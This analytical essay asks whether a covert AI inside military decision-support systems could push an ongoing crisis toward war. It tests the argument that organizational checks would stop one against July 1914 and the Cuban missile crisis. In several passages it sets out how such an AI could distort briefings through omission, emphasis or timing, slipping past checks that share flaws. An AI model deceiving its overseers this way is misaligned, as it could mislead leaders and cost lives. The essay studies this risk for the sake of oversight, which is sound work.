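# Whether a Hidden AI Could Tip a Crisis Already Under Way

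## The argument that organizational checks would stop a hidden AI, and what it assumes

Armed forces and intelligence services now use artificial intelligence to sort intercepted messages, summarize reports and rank possible responses. Software that gathers information, summarizes it or recommends actions for people who keep the formal decision is usually called a decision-support system. The spread of these systems has sharpened a worry from AI safety research that an AI system might appear to do its assigned work while pursuing an aim its operators do not know about. Such a system, called a covert AI here, could in principle try to bring about a war.

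A common reply, the friction argument, is that a hidden AI's attempt to cause a war would fail because the analysts, officers, lawyers, ministers and allies involved in a decision to fight, along with their procedures and duplicate checks, would stop or expose it. This is most plausible for a war that starts from nothing. But wars commonly grow out of a crisis, a period in which leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and face a raised chance of war. It is a separate question whether the argument still holds in a crisis, when armies are already moving and a covert AI need only slant or delay a report.

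Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. States go to war because people decide to. An AI system that does not command weapons has to work through those people.
2. To bring two countries from peace to war, a covert AI would have to supply a whole chain of causes: a threat that leaders believe in, a reason to answer it with force, forces in position, an order.
3. At each link it would meet checks. A check is any person, rule or second source that could stop or correct a false report or a bad decision, such as an analyst who knows the region, a satellite image of an empty road, or a minister who dislikes being rushed.
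4. The checks are numerous and fail for different reasons, so the chance that all of them miss is far smaller than the chance that any one of them does.
5. A failed attempt leaves evidence. The operators can then withdraw the system, so it does not get many tries.
6. A covert AI therefore has a negligible chance of causing a war.

### Who argues this, and about what

Published versions of the argument defend parts of this list, usually in answer to some other question. The broadest is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay addresses catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing checks on consequential decisions, from financial controls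 to safety regulations, create "multiple layers of protection" against it. They also argue that organizations give a system a role in such decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. They treat deception by an AI as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the system's internals and using other AI tools to detect it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

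This argument may not carry over well to war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper treatment. Their prediction about persuasion also doesn't cover the case that matters most here. A leader who orders a strike in a crisis usually believes that it serves the country's interest, and a mistaken view of what the other side is doing may be enough to convince them.

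RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described its findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: an objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. It also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. Like step 2, this argument lists many conditions that must all hold for the AI to succeed. The team judged that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would most likely not cause extinction. But it asked only about extinction, so its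 conclusions don't cover a nuclear war that left survivors.

Four other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, discuss war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. As RAND summarizes it, four of the six ways are political and economic: shifts in the balance of power, preventive attacks on a rising rival, easier aggression, and social upheaval that leaders try to deflect with conflict abroad. The other two are unintended military action by an AI system and decision-support tools that give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice. The researchers think these are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms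 limit the risk. The article comes closer than the other published versions to the friction argument as applied to war. It allows that advice that is wrong or too aggressive could raise the risk of miscalculation, but RAND's summary does not mention the possibility that the advice has a hidden purpose.

The strategist Peter W. Singer makes the narrowest version of the argument in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine and that no leader will blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. His reasons are that there is no training data on nuclear wars, that adversaries could manipulate a system's inputs, and that politicians who would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice will hardly let it pick a target. This is persuasive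 about delegation, but it does not address a leader's own judgment, which is shaped by briefings that software may have helped to write, so one can accept the whole essay and still doubt step 6. Singer also holds that AI is making a nuclear war started by humans more likely, through arms racing, misperception, and weapons that cut the time for verifying and answering an attack from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, similarly sets launch decisions aside and sees the main effect in how machines change human thinking about escalation.

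*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) also supports the friction argument, pointing out that AI works best with plentiful data and repeated trials, and that war offers little of either. A covert AI would face the same shortage, because it would have to predict, without practice, how two frightened governments would react to a nudge.

The shortage also weakens the idea that organizations will vet a system before they rely on it. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defense program and argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before it was needed. Inspecting a neural network, the kind of AI that includes language models, can't easily replace such a test. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that these networks are difficult to understand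 because they recognize patterns in data differently from humans. Tests can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a civilian tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A system's good record in calm periods is weak evidence of how it will behave in a crisis, and weaker still if the system has a reason to behave well until then.

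### Checks in series

The force of step 4 is arithmetical. Suppose a false report must pass *n* checks, and that check *i* misses it with probability *m*ᵢ. If the checks fail independently of one another, the probability that the report passes all of them is the product

P = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

If eight checks each miss 30% of attempts (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), multiplying their miss rates gives 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000. Because eight mediocre safeguards together make a very good one, the friction argument appeals even to people with a low opinion of bureaucracies.

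This result depends on all eight checks being applied and working independently. If the deadline cuts off the slower process that includes six of them, the report meets only two checks, and 9% of attempts get through, more than a thousand times as many as with all eight. If all eight are applied but rely on the same source, they may act as a single check, and 30% get through. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same source, assumption or system.

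Even a little of it does a lot of damage. Let *c* be the probability that some shared flaw defeats every check together, and let the checks be independent otherwise. Then

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ.

With eight checks that each miss 30%, and a *c* of only 5%, P is just over 5%. Eighty checks would hardly lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in complex organizations, had similar doubts about redundancy long before language models.

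There is reason to expect shared flaws where governments rely on AI. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. According to a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, the essay also argues that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services will probably rely on the same foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products), built from overlapping data. Their assessments could then agree without being independent. This is a forecast, and an agency that keeps its own human sources and interprets their reports itself would partly avoid the problem.

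A check also depends on somebody having doubts. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With that advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for error made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without the advice. An intelligence analyst has training, colleagues and usually more time than a participant in an experiment, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The direction of the effect is still a problem for step 4, because an organization can count a human reviewer as a check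 even when that reviewer no longer says "I don't know."

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that when a person must approve every output of a system, the person tends to become a rubber stamp or the arrangement loses out to a less safe one. They put more trust in audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The formal rules for military decision-support systems are limited. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyzes intelligence or ranks courses of action. Meanwhile, most parts of the US military were using Anthropic's Claude model daily by early 2026, paired with the military's Maven system, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. Anthropic discusses in its risk reports whether its models could sway government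 decisions.

### Starting a war and tipping one

The main objection to the friction argument concerns step 2, which says that a covert AI must supply the whole chain of causes. This is true of initiating a war, that is, bringing about a war between states that were not already close to one. In a crisis, other people have already supplied most of the chain. The dispute exists, troops are at the border, war plans have been brought out, and each side half expects an attack. A covert AI could still exert marginal influence, which means making a small change to information, emphasis or timing that alters the probability of war in a crisis others began. Such a change may face few checks, since it doesn't require anyone to do anything unusual. It also doesn't need to succeed every time to matter, though a distortion that gets past every check may still change nothing.

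Organizational checks catch some kinds of distortion better than others. A decision-support system that condenses several hundred overnight reports about a neighboring army into two pages for the cabinet could distort them in several ways. It could distort by content, falsely stating that a tank division has left its barracks. It could distort by omission, dropping the report that the division's officers are still on leave. It could distort by emphasis, writing only true sentences but putting the troop movements in the first line and the neighbor's offer of talks near the bottom of page two. Or it could distort by timing, delivering the offer complete and accurate forty minutes after the cabinet's meeting has ended.

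Organizational checks work best against invented facts, which are the crudest tool a hidden AI would have. A second source can contradict a false statement about tanks, but it can expose an omitted report only if someone has that report and notices it is missing. Checking facts does not correct misleading emphasis. If the AI delays a message, the delay will probably show up in the logs, but only after the meeting.

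An AI system can also emphasize or omit information without any ill will. Head Topics relates Yarhi-Milo's example of the night in 2011 when Barack Obama asked advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. They had substantially the same data but gave different estimates. An AI system that blended their views into a probability of 63.7% would have given the president a more precise number but hidden the disagreement, which was arguably the most useful information available to him.

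A good reply from defenders of the friction argument is that crises also draw scrutiny. People check information more carefully when they know a mistake could kill millions. Reports that would go unread in a quiet month reach ministers, who ask where they came from. Agencies add staff, allies call with their own information, and the other government has strong reason to send reassurance if it does not want a war.

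An incident during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran partly supports them. CNN reported it on September 18, and the details here come from *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai on the military risks of US–Chinese rivalry in AI. That spring the US military received intelligence that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops took off in aircraft to board the ship and seize the cargo. Minutes before the operation was due to begin, officials who were still looking for corroboration discovered that the report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model, which had apparently mixed classified signals intelligence with material from the internet and misidentified the cargo as nuclear material.

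Toyo Keizai says the human in the loop worked, but also calls the episode evidence of a serious vulnerability. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the same incident to illustrate how little comfort a human in the loop provides. Both readings fit the facts, since a check did stop the operation, but only after the report had got past everyone who had to approve launching armed aircraft. The error was also a distortion of content, which is the kind that corroboration is good at finding.

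Scrutiny also takes time, which is short in a crisis. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI under extremely compressed timelines. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to overload decision-makers with information in high-stakes crises, and an overloaded reader is likely to rely more on the summary. A crisis therefore adds checks but shortens the time in which they can work. Determining which effect is larger requires examining cases, because it can't be calculated.

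The historical cases have a serious limit because the people who distorted, delayed or misread information were human, and most of them made honest mistakes. Their record shows how governments under pressure respond to distortion, but it is not evidence of what AI systems intend or whether any of them would try to cause a war. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, a covert AI could choose its moment and avoid the checks it knows about. On the other hand, people who sincerely believe a false report will defend it when others challenge it, and a covert AI might have no such allies.

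Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. How near was war before the distortion entered? This separates initiating from marginal influence.
2. What was distorted: content, omission, emphasis or timing?
3. Which checks did the distortion meet, and did any of them share a source?
4. Did it change a decision? Leaders who had already made up their minds would have acted the same way without it.
5. When did somebody find it out: before the decision, soon enough to reverse it, or years later in an archive?

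The answers are fairly clear for the Chinese ship. The United States was at war with Iran and at peace with China, although one person familiar with the episode said it could have started a war with China. The distortion was in content. Officials who kept looking for corroboration caught it minutes before the boarding, after the analyst and whoever approved the flight had missed it. It changed the decision to launch the aircraft and nearly changed the decision to board. The public learned of it months later.

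## July 1914 and the handling of messages between the capitals

The same five questions are harder to answer for the crisis of July 1914, which did end in war. Governments conducted it largely by telegram, and officials in several capitals delayed, trimmed or misread messages while armies prepared to move. Historians have had most of the documents for a century and can often establish who knew what, and when, to the hour, but they still disagree about whether better information would have prevented the war.

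The outline below mostly follows 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, an encyclopedia article by the historian Annika Mombauer.

- **28 June.** Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.
- **5 July.** Kaiser Wilhelm II promises Austria-Hungary Germany's full support against Serbia, even if that means war with Russia.
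- **23 July.** Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum that ministers in Vienna have designed to be unacceptable.
- **25 July.** Serbia accepts almost all of it. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations, and Russia begins preliminary military measures the next day.
- **28 July.** Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- **30 July.** Tsar Nicholas II orders Russia's general mobilization, to begin on the 31st.
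- **1 August.** Germany declares war on Russia.
- **3 August.** Germany declares war on France.
- **4 August.** German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

The main figures in Berlin besides the Kaiser were the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, and the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke. Count Leopold Berchtold was foreign minister in Vienna, Sergei Sazonov in St. Petersburg and Sir Edward Grey in London.

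### Why hours mattered

Mobilizing an army in 1914 meant calling up its reservists and moving them to the frontiers by rail, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to send most of its army west, defeat France, and then turn on Russia, which needed longer to assemble its forces. Every day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited left Germany less time to defeat France first.

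German officers pressed this point on the civilians. Karl Kautsky, a socialist who edited the German government's documents after the war, printed much of the evidence in *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern*, a book very hostile to the Kaiser. In a memorandum of 29 July, the General Staff told Bethmann that only a miracle could now prevent war and that the military position was getting worse by the day. Kautsky also quotes a Belgian diplomat's account that on 1 August the army's leaders refused to delay the mobilization order by even 24 hours. Other governments could treat mobilization as a precaution, and Russia and Austria-Hungary had both mobilized in 1913 and then stood down. But the German plan required troops to cross neutral borders almost at once, so a German order to mobilize was close to a decision for war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive",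 the widespread belief that the attacker had the advantage, created or magnified many of the dangers that made the crisis uncontrollable.

The Austrian General Staff did not expect to be able to advance on Serbia before 12 August, so its timetable did not require a declaration of war on 28 July. Berchtold explained Vienna's hurry in a submission to Emperor Franz Joseph, quoted in Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014). He wrote that unless a declaration of war cleared the situation, the Triple Entente (Russia, France and Britain) might make another attempt at a peaceful settlement.

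A telegram could therefore do damage simply by arriving late, even if its text was unchanged. Project Rastko, an online library of Serbian culture, reproduces the Orange Book, the collection of telegrams that the Russian government published to defend its conduct. In one dated 27 July, the Russian ambassador in Paris complained that news of the Serbian reply had taken twenty hours to arrive from Belgrade. A French telegram with instructions to support Russia's representations was sent at the special urgent rate at eleven in the morning on the 25th and arrived at six o'clock, when the ultimatum expired. The ambassador was certain that the Austrian telegraph office had delayed it on purpose, but he offered no proof.

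### The "Halt in Belgrade" proposal

Serbia's reply was conciliatory enough to embarrass the governments that wanted to reject it. Yellin, whose account draws on Sean McMeekin's book *July 1914*, writes that it reached Berlin on the night of 27 July and that Bethmann and Jagow did not wake the Kaiser to show it to him, because they wanted Austria-Hungary to declare war before he could intervene. The Kaiser read it on the morning of the 28th and wrote to his government that every reason for war had gone. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, as a pledge that Serbia would keep its promises, and said he was ready to mediate on that basis. Historians call this the "Halt in Belgrade" proposal.

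Berchtold telegraphed the declaration of war from Vienna at 11:10 the same morning, 28 July, and it reached the Serbian prime minister at 12:30 (*Primary Documents*).

Bethmann passed an altered version of the Kaiser's idea on to Vienna late that evening. He kept the occupation of Belgrade but left out the Kaiser's view that there was no longer any reason for war. The Kaiser had meant the occupation as security for concessions Serbia had already made, whereas Bethmann presented it as a way to enforce the Austrian demands. He stressed that Russia must bear the responsibility if the war spread. He also instructed the ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, to avoid giving any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. Bethmann distorted the Kaiser's message through timing, omission and emphasis, though he put little in the telegram that was factually wrong.

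The chancellor's distortion of the Kaiser's wishes met almost no checks. Only the Kaiser could overrule the chancellor, and according to Daily Kos' *Countdown to World War I July 29 1914* (2014), he did not know that his subordinates were ignoring his wishes. Moltke did know the Kaiser's view, because Wilhelm had sent it to him separately, but a second informed reader is a check only if he objects to the distortion. The military leaders wanted Vienna to move quickly and, as Mombauer notes, kept encouraging their Austrian colleagues to do so.

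Bethmann had treated an earlier message in much the same way. On 27 July he forwarded a British mediation proposal to Vienna without recommending it, and apologized for having to forward it. He then told London that he had begun mediating along the lines Grey wanted.

The best evidence that relaying the Kaiser's proposal faithfully would have failed comes from Vienna. Bethmann finally sent blunt telegrams there just before three in the morning on 30 July, after Grey had warned that Britain might not stay out of a wider war. In one, he refused to let Austria-Hungary drag Germany into a world war. By then, Rauchensteiner writes, Vienna was already certain that it would have to fight Russia too. On the 31st Berchtold told his fellow ministers that only occupying Belgrade would gain the monarchy nothing, even if Russia consented. They agreed to answer the British proposal politely and continue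 the campaign. These same ministers would have received a faithful version of the Kaiser's proposal three days earlier.

Nobody found out what Vienna would have done under real German pressure. Mombauer judges that Bethmann's efforts came far too late and were not forceful enough. At 9 pm on 30 July he sent a telegram urgently recommending that Austria-Hungary accept Grey's proposal, and at 11:20 pm he suspended it. His first draft explaining the suspension to Tschirschky cited the General Staff's alarm about military preparations in the east, but he replaced it with one citing a telegram from King George V. Kautsky thought the first explanation was the true one.

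The handling of the Kaiser's proposal is probably the distortion in July 1914 most likely to have mattered. It used up more than a day when Russia had not yet ordered general mobilization and the Kaiser, for once, wanted to stop.

### The clash at Temes-Kubin

In the same submission in which he worried about peace efforts, Berchtold told Franz Joseph that Serbian troops on Danube steamers had fired on Austro-Hungarian soldiers near Temes-Kubin, on the river's northern bank, and that a substantial skirmish had followed. He argued that since hostilities had begun, the army needed the legal freedom of a state of war. The reported attack was also cited in the declaration of war, which the Emperor signed. Only he could declare war, as the legal history *Die Kriegserklärung vom 28. Juli 1914 aus rechtshistorischer Sicht* explains, so his signature was the last check.

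There had been no skirmish. According to Rauchensteiner, the brigade on the spot recorded only that gunfire had stopped some Serbian steamers, which it then allowed to proceed, and that Serbian shots at Austro-Hungarian steamers had done no damage. The version that reached Vienna described a major engagement with an unknown number of dead and injured. The General Staff passed this to Berchtold before trying to confirm it, first in Budapest and then with the division's corps command, which knew nothing about it. By the end of 27 July, Berchtold had learned the truth and struck the sentence out.

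The check worked within about a day, and the declaration that Serbia received does not mention Temes-Kubin. But the Emperor had already signed a version that did, and Rauchensteiner found that Berchtold told him about the deletion only on 29 July, the day after the declaration went out. Vienna had meanwhile used the story in its diplomacy. On 27 July the Russian ambassador asked for restraint and was told this would be difficult because Serbia had already opened hostilities. On the 28th Franz Joseph told the king of Romania that Serbia had provoked a military engagement, and Berchtold told the British ambassador that the Serbs had fired first.

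Even so, the Emperor would probably have signed without the false report. When he learned the truth, he was at most annoyed, and he did not reprimand Berchtold because, as Rauchensteiner puts it, the Emperor had helped to prepare the war himself. The report mattered more as a pretext, which let Vienna present a war of choice as a defensive one to Italy, Romania, and the monarchy's own Slavs and Social Democrats. Rauchensteiner suspects that somebody ordered the report for this purpose. Archivists have searched for the original telegram but not found it, and the corps that supposedly sent it was not stationed in the area.

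### The Tsar's order and the Berlin newspaper

According to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, Nicholas II signed two decrees on 29 July, one for partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary and the other for general mobilization, against Germany as well. That evening he let the general order go forward, then canceled it shortly before it was due to go out because a conciliatory telegram had arrived from the Kaiser. Russia began a partial mobilization instead. The tsar's generals objected that this would disrupt a later general mobilization, and on the afternoon of the 30th Sazonov persuaded him to restore the general order.

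A single message from the Kaiser had changed Nicholas's decision about mobilization, but for less than a day. It also competed with other messages from Germany. On 29 July the German ambassador told Sazonov that Germany would mobilize unless Russia stopped its preparations, and Sazonov concluded that war was probably inevitable. Nicholas asked the Kaiser why the ambassador's tone was so different from the Kaiser's own, and suggested taking the dispute to the Hague for arbitration. Bethmann rejected arbitration at once.

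The next morning the Kaiser learned from another of the Tsar's telegrams that Russia had started its military measures days before. Daily Kos' *Countdown to World War I July 30 1914* (2014) recounts that he was furious, declared his own mediation mistaken and decided that he had to mobilize too. The direct exchange had calmed the Tsar for an evening but then convinced the Kaiser that his cousin had deceived him, even though a direct line between two rulers ought to be a good check, since neither depends on the other's ministers for what he hears.

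Later on 30 July a Berlin newspaper, the *Lokal-Anzeiger*, put out a special edition announcing that Germany had mobilized. The Russian ambassador telegraphed the news home as fact. Jagow then telephoned him to say that the report was false, that the publisher had printed the sheets in advance to be ready for any outcome, and that the authorities had confiscated them. The ambassador sent a correction. Some people suspected that the edition was a trick to provoke Russia. A wartime British chronology, which *On This Day* reproduces, places the denial after the ambassador had had time to send his telegram.

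Bethmann wrote on 31 July that the rumor might explain Russia's mobilization, but Sidney Fay, an American historian who studied the sequence in the 1920s, concluded that the ambassador's telegram arrived too late to influence the Tsar. The false report was also unusually easy to correct, because the German foreign ministry knew the truth, had strong reason to make it known and could do so by telephone.

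A less famous error, in a telegram from the Russian ambassador in Vienna, may have done more harm. On 28 July he reported that the order for general mobilization had been signed there. By Kautsky's dating, Austria-Hungary did not order general mobilization until the 31st. It had called up eight army corps on the 25th for the campaign against Serbia. But on the 29th Russia's representative in Berlin told Jagow that Austria-Hungary was also mobilizing on the Russian frontier and that Russia had to respond. Nothing shows that the ambassador's telegram decided the matter in St. Petersburg, but the Russian government had little reason to question it because it matched what they already feared.

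### Lichnowsky's telegram

At 11:14 am on 1 August Prince Karl Max von Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, telegraphed that Grey had proposed British neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Gazette's *World War 1*, relying on work by the historian Harry Young, describes this as a misunderstanding between the two men. The telegram reached the Kaiser late that afternoon, just after he had ordered mobilization. He was elated and wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke protested that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser ordered a division about to enter Luxembourg to wait and telegraphed his acceptance to George V. The King replied that there must be some misunderstanding, and late that night the Kaiser told Moltke to carry on. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

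A mistaken message halted the opening move of the western campaign for a few hours. It had no lasting effect because the Kaiser asked the British king directly and got an answer the same day, and because Moltke had no workable plan for fighting only in the east. Lichnowsky may not have been at fault. Another 1914-1918-online article, on the war's origins, notes that he later rejected the claim that he had misunderstood Grey. The mistake had pointed toward a smaller war, and correcting it put the larger one back on schedule, so checking a message for accuracy does not necessarily protect peace.

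A related misreading may have mattered more. On 26 July George V told the Kaiser's brother, Prince Henry, that Britain would try to remain neutral. Henry reported this in a letter of the 28th and added that he doubted Britain could stay neutral permanently. The Kaiser, who had already been counting on British neutrality, took the King's words as a promise until Grey's warning arrived. Mombauer relates that some historians think Berlin would have urged Vienna to keep the peace if it had known earlier that Britain would fight. Grey could hardly have told Berlin sooner, since his cabinet was divided until Germany threatened Belgium.

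### How open the outcome was

If leaders in Vienna and Berlin wanted a war, or at least accepted one, small distortions mattered less. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had deliberately sought or accepted war in pursuit of power in Europe. Historians who share his view point to December 1912, when the Kaiser summoned his generals and admirals to a "war council". According to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), they agreed to postpone any general conflict until the summer of 1914, when Germany would have enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest warships. If this view is right, Bethmann's edits carried out a policy, and he would have sent a more accurate telegram only if that policy had been different. Marc Trachtenberg, whose argument H-Diplo/ISSF discusses, agrees that Germany fought a preventive war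 but finds similar thinking in Russia and France.

Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* emphasizes the role of Vienna, where he thinks no Serbian reply would have been enough. The Austrian ambassador in Berlin, Szoegyeny-Marich, did nothing to slow matters down. He reported on 5 July that the Kaiser saw no need to wait before acting against Serbia (Szoegyeny-Marich, 1914, *The Blank Check*).

*The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 2012) describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk. On this reading, information could matter more, because someone taking such a risk may try to withdraw on learning that the odds are worse than he thought. Bethmann tried to do so on 30 July, once he expected Britain to fight.

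Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* spreads responsibility across all the capitals, and McMeekin emphasizes Russia's early and secret military preparations. If they are right, a misleading message could have affected more decisions. But leaders who took risks were not necessarily misinformed about them. Herwig (2011) argues in *Military Doomsday Machine* that decision-makers in every country recognized the hazards.

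In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, the political scientist Jack Levy tried to separate what leaders wanted from how badly they managed the crisis. He considered four possible outcomes: a negotiated settlement, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war, and a world war that included Britain. Looking back on the article, Levy writes that war was already likely when Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, given the alliances, interests and domestic problems of the states involved. Leaders had some room to maneuver, but not much, and it shrank as the crisis went on.

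Yet Levy and Mulligan (2021) point out in *Why 1914 but Not Before* that the crises of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 all passed without a great-power war under similar conditions. Slow-moving causes therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although political scientists such as Richard Ned Lebow and William Thompson still dispute how much the particular trigger in 1914 mattered.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating several wars as one. War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia was almost certain by 23 July. Vienna had instructed its envoy in Belgrade to break off relations however Serbia answered, so the invented skirmish could add little. The spread of the war to Russia, Germany and France was less certain, and Bethmann's altered relay and the Kaiser's hopes of British neutrality could have made a difference there. That difference could be no larger than the remaining chance of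 peace, which was not very large if Levy is right about the odds.

The people who made the most consequential changes also had powers that an AI tool would lack. Bethmann could instruct an ambassador and keep a document from the Kaiser overnight. Berchtold could put a claim before the Emperor, remove it after the Emperor had signed, and explain himself two days later. Colleagues went along with both men because of the offices they held. A decision-support system can only provide a summary, which its reader may ignore.

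A hidden AI's position is closer to that of more obscure people. On 29 July somebody in Berlin prepared the Kaiser's copy of a telegram from Lichnowsky and left out the passage recording that Germany had already accepted four-power mediation in principle. Somebody else exaggerated a few shots on the Danube into a battle. Neither act required high rank, and Kautsky and Rauchensteiner do not name the people responsible. But Kautsky thought the omission fitted Jagow's policy, and Rauchensteiner suspects that somebody commissioned the skirmish. If they are right, these distortions got through because somebody in office wanted them to, and a hidden AI could not count on that kind of help.

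## The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962

Some of the officials who altered messages in July 1914 wanted a war or were willing to risk one. In October 1962 neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war, and most of the errors that brought nuclear war closer were not intended by anyone in Washington or Moscow.

On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th and spent six days debating them with a small group of advisers called the Executive Committee, or ExComm. On the 22nd he announced a "quarantine", in effect a naval blockade of military cargo, to begin on the 24th. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying missile equipment, but the missiles already in Cuba stayed. After an exchange of letters, he agreed on the 28th to dismantle them. In return Kennedy promised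 not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that a full American attack on the Soviet Union would have used about 3,500 nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had about 42 missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, and 160 long-range bombers.

### Two journalists on 26 October

By Friday the 26th each government was desperate to know what the other intended, and each learned something misleading from an American reporter.

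Warren Rogers of the *New York Herald Tribune* had been loudly telling friends that he was going to Florida to cover the invasion of Cuba. Soviet intelligence heard of it and reported that the invasion was two days away. Khrushchev's son Sergei describes his father's reaction in *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (American Heritage, 2002). Khrushchev had a draft letter offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade and also took its missiles out of Turkey and Italy. Alarmed by the report, he cut the demand about Turkey and Italy. The same day, a Soviet diplomat took Rogers to lunch and learned that the invasion was off for the moment. Khrushchev read this on Saturday morning, decided he had been too hasty, and sent a second letter that restored the demand about Turkey.

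If this account is right, a reporter's talk changed the Soviet terms twice in about a day. The second letter baffled the Americans, some of whom wondered whether there had been a coup in Moscow. The invasion rumor had some basis, since Norris writes that the United States had plans ready to invade on the 28th if Khrushchev refused. But Sergei Khrushchev was writing forty years later, in his father's defense, and the KGB's files contradict part of what he says about the second journalist.

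On Friday, October 26, John Scali of ABC News had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement. The Soviets would dismantle their bases in Cuba under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took this for the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership. That evening Scali met Feklisov again and told him, on the highest authority, that Washington saw "real possibilities" in the proposal.

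The Soviet leadership had made no such offer. Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, compared Scali's story with the cables in the KGB's archive. In Feklisov's version, Scali was the one who feared war and wondered aloud whether Castro could offer to remove the missiles. Feklisov did not cable Moscow about the conversation until around midnight. The cable arrived on Saturday afternoon, took about an hour to decipher and summarize, and then stayed in the KGB chairman's office for four more hours. By the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent both of his letters. We may never know which man first suggested the terms, and The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) adds that it has never been clear whether Feklisov had instructions.

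The mistake mattered because Khrushchev's first letter was vague. He wrote that Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, but he did not plainly promise to remove the missiles. The ExComm read the letter together with Feklisov's supposed terms and concluded that it had an acceptable offer. Two Soviet sources seemed to agree. But Fursenko and Naftali think that Scali and Feklisov were probably reviving a formula that United Nations head U Thant and others had been suggesting since the 24th. The match was therefore much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

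This error favored peace because it encouraged officials to believe a deal was available. It may not have changed much, because Kennedy chose not to settle the crisis through Scali. On the night of the 27th he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

### Three incidents on 27 October

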